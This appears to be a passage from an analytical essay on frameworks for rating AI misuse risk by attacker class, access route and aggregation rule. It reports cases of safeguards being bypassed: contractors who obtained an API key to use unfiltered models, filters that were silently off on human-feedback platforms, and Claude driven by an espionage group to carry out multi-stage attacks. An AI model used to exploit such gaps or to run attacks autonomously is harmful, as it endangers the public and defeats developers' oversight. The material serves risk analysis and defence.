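The matrix for the invented model Heron had rows for novices, expert teams and state programmes. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, would be hard to place in it. The group had trained scientists, like an expert team, and Zhang estimates that its sarin programme cost roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars, within a tier that he associates with states and near-states. Yet the attack killed just over a dozen people, which is closer to what one might expect from a weaker group and far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

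Part of the explanation may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task or working beside someone who can. One scholar Zhang draws on treats it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. She separates true experts from "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience developing weapons. A row called "expert teams" could include both groups, although a model might help them in very different ways.

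Aum would also fall between Anthropic's two thresholds. It had more than a basic technical background, and sarin was not a novel weapon. A model could help such a group substantially and still cross neither CB-1 nor CB-2, if it did little for beginners and couldn't replace a world-leading specialist. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so AI would not change much for them. He objects that making the task much easier still matters, and that calling a group "well-resourced" assumes the conclusion. Aum supports his objection, though it is only one case and more than thirty years old.

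The gap matters in practice because developers already act before a model crosses the higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds when it judged that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models met only CB-1. The post proposes warning levels between the two, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. The scale would be finer but would still measure what the model can do, so an Aum-like group would need its own attacker class.

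Heron's matrix has no class for a lone scientist with a doctorate, who is neither a novice nor a team. This person may know as much as a member of an expert team but has little money and no colleagues to share the work. The omission could be serious, since someone with a real university post might also pass the vetting for an account with fewer filters. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described case studies of scientific researchers suspected of misuse, in what seems to be Anthropic's September threat report. WDBO's more cautious account referred to research that could have led to biological weapons.

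Attackers can also change class by spending money. Zhang's other worked example is a criminal group of five people with moderate funds and useful tools but only modest knowledge of their targets. If they hire an expert, within a week they have more knowledge and less money. An assessor could place them in the class they occupy before the hire or the one they could afford to join. Zhang's attributes separate what attackers already control from what they can buy, so the assessor can see this choice but still has to make it. Some resources are also harder to buy than others, and a gang can rent servers far more easily than it can find a willing virologist who can be trusted to keep quiet.

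A state that arms a proxy splits the resources for an attack between two parties. The state might supply a weapon or a stolen copy of a model, while a militia with little technical skill carries out the attack. Heron's matrix rates the risk from novices with stolen weights as very low because they could not steal the weights themselves, but they would not need to if a state gave them a copy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment from 2026 that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, though this is not evidence that any of them would share a weapon.

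STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cybersecurity threats, partly solves the proxy problem by recording an attacker's role, such as "sponsor", as well as its type and sophistication. A matrix could use a similar label to show that one class might act through another. This would avoid adding a row for every possible partnership, which would soon make the table unreadable.

### Why one ladder cannot rank them all

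Zhang scores two example attackers on the attributes in the table above. In the table's order, the graduate researcher gets 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and the criminal group gets 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2. The criminals score higher on skill with AI, organisation, infrastructure and money, and the researcher scores higher on knowledge and time, so the two can't be ranked until someone decides how much each attribute counts.

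Adding up the scores gives the criminals 15 and the researcher 13, but this treats a step in money as equal to a step in knowledge. Zhang does not add them, although the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, uses a similar points system to rate "attack potential". The right weights depend on the attack. The criminals are clearly more capable of a quick extortion campaign against companies, but most people would worry more about the microbiologist with a laboratory and several months to spare if the attack involved a dangerous microbe.

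A ladder can therefore rank attackers for one task, as RAND's does for stealing weights, but a single ladder for cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft would misrank attackers for at least some of those tasks. A matrix can avoid this problem if its rows are reference cases rather than ranks. The rows might be a lone scientist, an expert team and a criminal group with money to hire people, without any claim about which is strongest overall.

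### Whether AI erodes the classes

The argument against dividing attackers into classes at all is that AI could make the classes obsolete. If a model can supply expert knowledge and coordinate work that once needed a team, knowing that an attacker is a beginner working alone is no longer very informative. Anthropic's data on cyber misuse provide some support for this argument.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts they had enough detail about, summarised what each user had done, and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

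They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying these scores would have given a zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and the investigators wanted such cases to stand out. The total therefore measures how much concern an account deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

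Technical sophistication was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Its correlation with the other components was 0.28, so it accounted for only about 8% of their variation. When Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the score, the six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order. The number of techniques a user tried was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27, and neither was whether they used the chatbot, the programming interface or Anthropic's coding tool.

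The tasks users gave the model were more revealing. Fifty-four accounts used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. An espionage group connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out many stages of an attack on its own. The group received the highest possible score, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. Guru and colleagues concluded that the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration".

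The investigators also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More users with low or moderate skill were asking for help with live operations, not only with preparation. The investigators acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The correlation doesn't support the words "no longer". It covers a single year, and the investigators report no equivalent figure from before people had these tools, so it shows that the relationship is weak but not that it has weakened. The sample consists of people whom Anthropic caught. The most skilled attackers may have avoided detection or used other models, and their absence could make skill look less important than it is. An expert may also need less help from Claude, which would lower one component of the score even if the expert were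 very dangerous. These findings concern cyberattacks, where a model can carry out much of the work itself, whereas someone making a biological weapon still has to handle materials in a laboratory.

Even if AI narrows the gap in what attackers can achieve, an assessor can still divide them into classes based on what they have before they use the model. Zhang, for example, defines domain knowledge as expertise "independent of what AI can provide" and counts only existing assets as infrastructure. A novice who completes an expert's task with a model's help is then still a novice, and the result should raise the rating for the novice class.

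Classes defined by prior skill would be most informative if AI reduced the differences between attackers. A developer that rated novices "low" one year and "high" the next would be reporting the change that critics expect. If every class had the same rating, readers would learn that a lack of prior skill no longer limited attackers. An assessor who moved each successful beginner into the expert class would keep the novice rating permanently low and hide the increased risk.

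The definition is easier to apply before a release than afterwards. In trials on novices, evaluators can check participants' education when they recruit them. Investigators reading a banned user's conversations usually have to infer the user's skill from behaviour, some of which the model may have improved. A user who pastes in polished code may be a good programmer or may have got the code from Claude the day before. The sophistication ratings in the June study might therefore partly measure AI assistance, in which case the 0.28 correlation is weak evidence of how much attackers' prior skills matter.

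The assessor also has to decide whether to count what an attacker learned from earlier models as prior skill. A student who has spent two years learning from older chatbots has real knowledge by the time a new one appears. If that knowledge counts as prior skill, the new model's contribution looks smaller, even though AI supplied much of what the student knows. Anthropic's comparison for CB-2, a world with only the best AI of 2023, keeps the starting point fixed. But it becomes harder to apply each year, as fewer people remain whose training and working habits were not influenced by later models.

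## Dividing the ways of reaching a model

An attacker with a public chatbot account faces every protection the developer has built, while one with a copy of the weights can remove most of them. The main access routes fall between these extremes, and each leaves a different set of safeguards in place.

| Access route | Who can use it | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Public chat product** | Anyone who opens an account | Trained refusals, safety instructions from the developer, filters, monitoring, bans |
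| **Programming interface** | Customers who connect their own software to the model | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring, bans |
| **Vetted access** | People and organisations that the developer has approved | The vetting itself, trained refusals, monitoring, narrower filters |
| **Staff and contractors** | Employees, and outside workers who rate or test the model | Hiring checks, plus whatever filters and monitoring the developer applies to internal use |
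| **Stolen weights** | The thief, and anyone to whom the thief gives a copy | Trained refusals, until someone removes them; security matters only before the theft |
| **Openly released weights** | Anyone who downloads them | Trained refusals, until someone removes them |

The first two routes differ less than the others. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its chat site, the safety instructions that the site adds to each conversation improved how the model handled harmful requests. Customers who use the programming interface usually write their own instructions, so their conversations may not include the site's safety instructions.

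A much larger change comes when the developer no longer runs the model. Zhang describes access as a spectrum, from systems that only a company's staff can use to releases that include the weights, data and code. He sees the public release of the weights as the critical boundary, after which the developer can no longer update the filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down.

Staff usually get a model first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A risk statement published at launch therefore comes after the staff route has been open for some time. Monitoring of that route can also be incomplete. In its August risk report, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not yet cover all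 employees, or all use on computers with very sensitive resources.

Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. However, they would have developers give regulators most of the information about insider threats in confidence. A public matrix might then have to leave its staff column empty, with a note that a regulator has the details, so readers would at least know that the route exists.

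### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | The general public | Vetted individuals and organisations |
| **Biology** | The same safeguards as the earlier Fable 5 | More permissive safeguards for members of the Life Sciences Verification Program |
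| **Cyber** | Filters block risky dual-use requests, but anyone may look for vulnerabilities in source code | More permissive safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program, "in the near future" |

Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, so they can benefit from the model for one defensive task without direct access to it.

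Anthropic gives one verdict on chemical and biological misuse for both products. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, and judges "with some uncertainty" that it falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It calls the remaining risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible", given its filters, its checks on people exempt from those filters, its work on finding and fixing weaknesses, and its protection of the weights.

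That rating doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each product. Fable 5.1 is open to far more people, including people with no relevant training, but has stricter filters. Mythos 5.1 is open to fewer people, but they are more likely to have the skills and equipment to act on an answer. A security officer deciding whether to tighten the filters or the vetting would need a separate rating for each product.

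For cyber misuse, the executive summary gives no comparable rating. It describes the pair as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released. For Fable 5.1, the company deliberately set the filters to block some harmless requests, and says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity way around them. That finding applies to the public product and does not cover what a dishonest member of a verification programme could do.

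Even the name "Mythos 5.1" is ambiguous in the system card. It refers to the restricted product, which keeps some safeguards, but when explaining its tests Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". Some of the biology tests used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse. Such results help estimate what a thief could do with the weights, but they may overstate what an approved biologist can get from a Mythos account.

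On the public route, a user may not get an answer from the model they chose. When a filter blocks a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. An attacker who asked about virology would therefore get help from the weaker model, and a rating of Fable 5's abilities would be a poor guide to how useful that help would be.

Developers can also change a route without changing the model. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, and in its tests the number of requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company aimed the change at harmless questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result, and checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The risk on the public route may therefore have changed very little. But a July rating of that route would have applied to the old filter,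 so a matrix needs dates on its columns as well as its rows.

Google uses the access route to decide how to classify a release. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that the company's framework treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment. That rating makes sense for novices, because few of them would qualify for access. It is less clearly right for a trained biologist with a legitimate job and bad intentions, because the programme is meant to give trained biologists access. A single rating for an access route can hide differences between attackers, just as a single rating for a model can.

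Records of actual misuse don't yet show which route is most dangerous. The cases in Anthropic's September threat report, from December 2025 to August 2026, mainly involved its generally available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The restrictions on its strongest models may have limited misuse, but those models also had fewer users and had been available for less time.

### Eleven months without filters

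Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to compare its models' answers, assess their safety and look for faults. The workers' judgements, known as human feedback, help improve the models. The company's biological filters did not run on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, it turned off the blocking and the logging, so the conversations did not reach any of Anthropic's review systems. The roughly 50,000 people with access produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

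The gap still existed when Anthropic published its February risk report. The safeguards listed in the report included real-time filters and manual vetting of users exempt from those filters. A reader could reasonably have concluded that every outsider who used the stronger models without filters had passed Anthropic's vetting.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model examine every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 had no such explanation. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the testing conversations. They found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap had probably done no harm, partly because most of the conversations were short.

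The review is reassuring, but its result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful conversations. The Next Web's account doesn't mention staff reading a sample of the conversations Sonnet 5 passed as harmless, which would have given some idea of how many harmful ones it missed. Staff also read only about 8% of the flagged testing conversations. Testers ask harmful questions as part of their job, so misuse by one of them would be harder to recognise than misuse by anyone else.

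In August, Anthropic corrected the February rating to "low" because the earlier report had overlooked this route. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls the change "quiet". Anthropic added that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, so the new rating also reflects the company's reduced confidence that it had found all the other routes.

The case supports the idea that an access route can matter more than the model, because the route changed the rating while the models' abilities stayed the same. But it is evidence of how a company assesses risk rather than of actual misuse, since Anthropic found no attack that the route had made possible.

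A separate incident also involved contractors. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and said that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

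Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thought it unlikely that the contractors had used this access for biological weapons. He worried more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers. The resulting model might have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, even though nobody had stolen the weights.

### Whether a matrix would have revealed the gap

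In February, Anthropic already had a list of eight ways to get lasting help from its better-protected models, and it still failed to consider the human-feedback platforms. A matrix with that list as its columns would have had the same gap. The matrix for the invented model Heron has no column for contractors either, and the six routes in the table above leave out distillation. A full table could even make an omission harder to notice, because readers may assume its author considered everything.

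A published list of columns lets outsiders check for missing routes. A worker at one of the vendors could have noticed that their own kind of access was not listed, which the words "very low" alone would not have shown. Outsiders sometimes know about a route before the developer does, as the tip about the stolen key shows. However, Anthropic's February report was already public and detailed, and The Next Web's account does not suggest that any reader noticed the missing platforms. Few contractors were likely to read a long risk report, and fewer still would have known that their filters were off.

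A developer could reduce the chance of an omission by basing the columns on who runs the model and whether the filters are on:

- the developer runs the model with all its filters;
- the developer runs the model with some or all of the filters off;
- somebody else runs the model.

Every route belongs in one of these groups, including routes nobody has thought of yet, but the columns only help if the developer checks what is actually running. To fill in the middle column, Anthropic would have had to find out who was using its models without full filters, and a proper search would have turned up the contractors. The search could not have relied on the usual logs, because the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off logging, so someone would have had to test the filters on each kind of traffic.

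The developer could also add a column for routes it has not identified. Any rating there would be a guess, but Anthropic already made such a judgement when it said that similar gaps are now more likely. A separate column would let readers see how much that suspicion affected the overall rating.

A matrix would also have made the correction clearer. Anthropic closed the gap in April but still described the risk from known weapons as "low" in September. Readers can't tell from that word how much of the rating comes from more capable models and how much from the possibility of further gaps. In a matrix, the rating in the contractor column could have gone back down after April while the rating in another column stayed the same or went up.

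### Who could steal the weights

An attacker's resources affect which routes are open to them, so the rows and columns of a matrix are connected. Google DeepMind relies on this connection in the policy that Zhang quotes. It expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain the most help with chemical and biological weapons, but considers them unlikely to steal weights protected at RAND's level 3.

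For a single attacker, the contribution of theft depends on the chance of obtaining the weights multiplied by the increase in the chance of a successful attack once they have them. These figures are invented:

| Attacker class | Chance of obtaining the weights | Increase in the chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 1 in 10,000 | 10 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Expert teams** | 1 in 100 | 5 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 |
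| **State programmes** | 1 in 5 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 500 |

Google DeepMind's argument implies that the novice cell is very small, even though novices would gain the most from the weights. The cell for modestly funded expert teams is probably small too. The state cell is small only if states would gain almost nothing. In this example, the figure for a state is 200 times that for a novice, although the state gains only a tenth as much from the model. There are many more potential novice attackers than states, so the totals for the two classes could be closer. The inverse relationship between resources and uplift doesn't by itself show that the whole column is small.

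The difficulty of theft also has no effect on the other columns. Novices can use a public product without stealing anything, so the risk there depends mostly on the filters. During the eleven months when Anthropic's filters were off, low-resourced attackers could have reached its models through a job. A developer that cited the difficulty of theft to support an overall rating of "low" would still have to assess these routes separately.

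Evidence that well-resourced groups gain a lot from AI would undermine the argument's first premise. Anthropic believes that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed up states' biological and chemical weapons programmes, and says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. CFG's *Beyond the binary* warns that openly released weights can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced actors. Neither claim is a measurement of how much a state would gain. But Google DeepMind's premise also rests partly on judgement. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company says it drew on published research, case studies and expert opinion to choose its weapons scenarios, and calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain".

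The second premise would fail if attackers with modest resources could obtain the weights. They might not have to steal the weights themselves, since a state or criminal group could steal a model and then sell, share or publish it. Because files are easy to copy, publishing the model once would give novices the same access as an open release. The novice cell therefore depends both on what novices could steal and on what the most capable thieves would do with a stolen model.

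Low-resourced attackers might also get better at stealing models. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's interface got unauthorised access to one of its strongest models without the resources of a foreign intelligence service. They did not get the weights, which may be much harder to steal, so the incident is only weak evidence against the premise. Much stronger evidence would be a documented theft of weights by a small group, or a controlled test in which such a group broke through level 3 protection with AI's help.

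Google DeepMind's threshold might miss evidence against the first premise. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's policy, the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that could enable low- to medium-resourced actors to pose a material risk of attack. A model that greatly helped states but did little for anyone else would not meet that definition. To rate the state cell, the company would need to test separately how much a model helps well-resourced teams.

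## Filling in a matrix and reducing it to one rating

Once a developer has chosen its attacker classes and access routes, it has to fill in each cell of the matrix and decide whether to combine the cells into one rating. The rule for combining them can change that rating even when the cells stay the same.

### Proposals for a matrix

*Threat Models* (2024), from the AI security company Irregular, is a one-page grid for cyber misuse. Its six rows run from non-technical users, through criminal organisations and security experts, to nation states and finally an AI model acting on its own. The three columns are kinds of uplift: more expertise, greater scale, and tools created by third parties. The expertise column lists running an attack from end to end for technical non-experts, and entirely new kinds of threat for nation states.

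The cells contain threats but no ratings, so the grid is more useful for planning tests than for reporting results. It also doesn't distinguish access routes, so a criminal who asks a public chatbot for help belongs in the same cell as one with a stolen copy of the model.

A workshop held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative focused on the ratings instead. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop's approach, in which a developer would place each AI system in a tier according to the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause, with the response to each tier fixed in advance. For example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the lesser harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

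Caputo and colleagues want these estimates to reflect what attackers can do, and how likely they are to steal the weights or defeat the safeguards. They suggest that governments supply some of the information, since an AI company would struggle to survey hostile groups. An assessor would need much the same information to fill in a matrix, but the workshop proposed using it to place a system in a tier, not to rate each combination of attacker and route.

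The nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* vary the attacker using RAND's five levels, from amateurs who send phishing emails to a top-priority espionage operation. The paper estimates the annual damage in dollars for each scenario. It assumes that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, so in effect it fills in a single column of the matrix, for a model with no working safeguards.

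They explain that they could have multiplied each estimate by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards at the time. If an assessor estimated this chance separately for each access route, the matrix would need a column for each route instead of a single column.

The modellers also dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. An assessor who does the same in a matrix should write "not plausible" in the cell, because a reader could take a blank to mean that nobody had assessed it.

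### Anthropic's summary table

The closest thing to a matrix in use is the summary table in the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic. Each of its four columns covers one threat, and the rows describe the threat, the models considered, their abilities, the safeguards, future plans and the overall risk. Rearranged, the ratings look like this:

| Threat | Attacker | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage by AI models** | None: the model acts by itself | Very low but not negligible |
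| **Automated research** | None in particular | Very low |
| **Known chemical and biological weapons** | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Very low but not negligible |
| **Novel chemical and biological weapons** | Moderately resourced actors, such as expert-backed teams | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The two weapons ratings differ in both the attacker and the weapon, so a reader can't tell whether the higher risk from novel weapons comes from the stronger attackers or the unfamiliar weapons. Anthropic doesn't rate the risk from a well-resourced team with a known weapon, or from a poorly resourced group with a novel one. In the row on abilities, however, it judges that Claude Opus 4.6 could not help novices enough for them to develop novel weapons.

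The two ratings also depend on different things. The rating for known weapons relies on safeguards, so a gap in the filters could change it, as later happened. The rating for novel weapons relies on Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams make them, so Anthropic lists only continued monitoring of what its models can do.

Access routes appear in the table only as safeguards. The column on known weapons mentions vetted accounts and stolen weights, but neither has its own rating.

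Below the table, Anthropic writes that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models". The highest of the four ratings is "low", so a worst-cell rule would give the same result, although Anthropic doesn't name a rule in the summary. The quoted sentence omits the "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons.

Anthropic then relies on this finding when it concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test compares total benefits with total harm. Four low risks can add up to one that is no longer low, so a low rating for each threat is not quite enough to support the conclusion.

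No developer appears to have published a full matrix that rates every attacker class on every access route. One could exist in a confidential document for a regulator, but readers of public reports have to piece the information together themselves.

### What goes into a cell

An assessor who wants to add or compare cells needs to express them in the same unit. A simple formula for one cell is:

> Added harm per year = attempts per year × uplift in the chance of success × harm if an attempt succeeds

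Here are three invented cells, with harm counted in deaths:

| Cell | Attempts per year | Uplift in the chance of success | Deaths if successful | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices, public product** | 100 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Expert teams, vetted access** | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |
| **A state, stolen weights** | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 |

The access route affects the first two factors. Filters on the public product reduce the uplift by blocking some of the useful help. The difficulty of theft reduces the number of attempts with stolen weights. If a state with the weights would make an attempt every two years, and it had a one-in-five chance of possessing them, the expected number would be 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 attempts per year.

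Ten deaths per year is a long-run average, and nearly every year would have none. In the novice cell, the model adds one successful attack per century, which kills 1,000 people. In the state cell, it adds one per thousand years, which kills 10,000. A government might reasonably worry more about the larger attack, even though the averages are equal. The cyber-risk modellers acknowledge this problem and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount.

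Tests of a model's abilities provide only part of what the formula requires. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that an assessor must also consider how many attackers would adopt a capability, who they are, and how much damage they could do. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

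Writing the email may never have been the hard part. Some scammers may even prefer clumsy messages, because anyone who replies to one is more likely to fall for the rest of the scam. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. If writing the email was not the obstacle, a high score for it would mean very little added harm.

By contrast, amateur phishing had the largest estimated increase in risk of the nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The estimates are for the AI of late 2025, while the FBI counted reports from two years earlier, so they could both be right. But an assessor would fill in this cell very differently depending on which source they used.

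The formula itself leaves out two effects, because a model can also encourage more people to try and make each successful attack worse. The full calculation subtracts the harm expected without the model from the harm expected with it:

> Added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm, with the model) − (attempts × chance of success × harm, without it)

Suppose the model raises the number of novice attempts from 100 to 150 a year and doubles their chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.0002, with 1,000 deaths per success. Expected deaths rise from 10 to 30 a year, so the model adds 20. The short formula gives only 10 because it uses the original 100 attempts. It is a fair approximation when the model mainly makes existing attempts more likely to succeed.

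The source of the estimates can also affect the result. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists. They used both methods for the small-business scenario, and the experts estimated much larger increases in risk than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If a matrix had human estimates in one row and simulated ones in the next, the difference between the rows might come from the method rather than the attackers.

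In two scenarios, the estimates implied that AI reduced the risk. The modellers attribute this partly to the simulated specialists' answers, which allowed for the possibility that AI tools might mislead or slow down an attacker, and partly to the narrow ranges in those answers, which lowered the average. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them helps experts who disagree see which factor they disagree about.

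### Sum, average or worst cell

An aggregation rule turns many cells into one rating. Suppose a developer calls any result under 20 "low" and applies three possible rules to two invented models, Egret and Plover. Egret's cells are 10, 10 and 10, and Plover's are 30, 0 and 0.

| Rule | Egret (10, 10, 10) | Plover (30, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 30: not low | 30: not low |
| **Average** | 10: low | 10: low |
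| **Worst cell** | 10: low | 30: not low |

The developer could rate both models low, neither, or only Egret, without changing any of the estimates. To interpret a "low" rating, a reader therefore needs to know the rule as well as the threshold.

The average is the hardest of the three to defend. With three cells, it is the sum divided by three, so a developer could make the two rules agree by setting the average's threshold at a third of the sum's. But adding a harmless cell lowers the average. If Plover's developer added three attacker classes that gained nothing from the model, the average would drop from 10 to 5, although expected deaths would stay the same.

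The worst-cell rule has the opposite weakness, because a developer can lower the result by dividing a cell. Suppose Plover's cell of 30 covers novices using the public product. The developer splits them into students, hobbyists and self-taught users, and each group accounts for 10. The worst cell is now 10 and Plover is rated "low", even though the same people have the same access to the same model.

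This could happen without any intent to mislead. There are good reasons to divide attackers more finely, such as separating a lone scientist from a team. Under this rule, though, a more careful assessment would tend to produce a more reassuring overall rating. A developer can prevent this by fixing the rows and columns before it sees the results. If it has to divide a cell later, it can divide the limit too. With a limit of 20 for all novices, three equal groups would each get about 6.7, and Plover would still fail.

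Splitting doesn't change the sum, but the sum is accurate only if the cells don't overlap. Some criminals break into computers and sell the stolen passwords to others, who carry out the ransomware attack. Most of the damage occurs after the sale. The sum is too high if an assessor counts that damage under both the seller and the buyer, and too low if the assessor leaves it out of each row on the assumption that the other covers it. The cyber-risk modellers had this difficulty with their scenario about password thieves. They also warn that their scenarios are too narrow to add up to the total risk from cybercrime.

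A more basic obstacle is that most published ratings are words. Nobody can specify how many low risks are equivalent to a medium one, according to an international standard quoted in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015). Assigning numbers to the words doesn't help. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but once the words have become 3 and 2, multiplying them seems natural, even though the resulting 6 has no clear meaning.

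When a matrix is filled in with words, the worst cell is the natural choice for the overall rating, because the assessor only has to know which word is higher. But that rating can be manipulated by splitting cells, and the rule that resists splitting requires developers to supply numbers that hardly anyone can estimate well.

There is still a reasonable case for using the worst cell as the overall rating, because it draws attention to the combination of attacker class and access route that most needs work and keeps a serious danger from being hidden among many small ones. The case for using the sum is that the people at risk care about the total harm, whichever attacker causes it.

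Neither rule determines how much risk is acceptable. Wilkinson and David (2009) argue in *Back to Basics* that engineers should use risk matrices to compare risks, not to decide whether a single risk is tolerable. A worst cell of "low" shows that no other cell is rated higher. To justify a release, the developer also has to explain why that level of risk is acceptable.

### Choosing remedies

Two models with the same total can need different remedies. Plover's 30 comes entirely from novices using the public product. Suppose a third model, Curlew, also totals 30, but all of it comes from a state with stolen weights. Better filters that halved the harm through the public product would lower Plover's total to 15, which is "low", but leave Curlew's at 30. Better protection of the weights would lower Curlew's total but not Plover's.

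Caputo and colleagues similarly distinguish security measures, which prevent theft, from deployment measures, which limit what users can do. In one approach they describe, a developer would estimate how much each measure reduces the risk and what it costs, then choose a combination that brings the system into an acceptable tier. The developer can tell from the total when the system has reached that tier, but needs to know which cells the risk is in to estimate what a measure would achieve.

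The estimate also has to allow for attackers who change routes. Suppose expert teams make ten attempts per year through the public product, with an uplift of 0.003 and 1,000 deaths per success, which gives 30 expected deaths per year. A new filter then blocks all useful help on that route. If four of the ten attempts move to vetted accounts with the same uplift, the vetted cell gains 12, so the filter reduces the total by 18 instead of 30.

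The total could even rise if the narrower filters on vetted accounts allowed an uplift of 0.01, because the four attempts would then add 40 deaths per year. The attackers might have ignored this route earlier because applying for an account took more effort. The numbers are invented and rather extreme, but they show why a developer that changes one safeguard should reassess the whole row.

There is little direct evidence of how often blocked attackers switch to another way of reaching an AI model. The cyber-risk modellers describe criminals adapting in other ways. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. Cl0p changed its method rather than its access route, so the example doesn't indicate how much of a filter's benefit a developer should expect to lose to switching.

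Several cells can also be wrong for the same reason. If the evaluators underestimated what a model can do, the ratings for novices, experts and states may all be too low. Nine low ratings based on the same tests are much weaker evidence of low risk than nine low ratings from separate investigations.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Engineers and public bodies have used a different kind of risk matrix for decades. One axis is the likelihood or frequency of an event, the other is its severity, and the cell where they meet gives a rating such as "medium". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these tables mathematically and found several faults:

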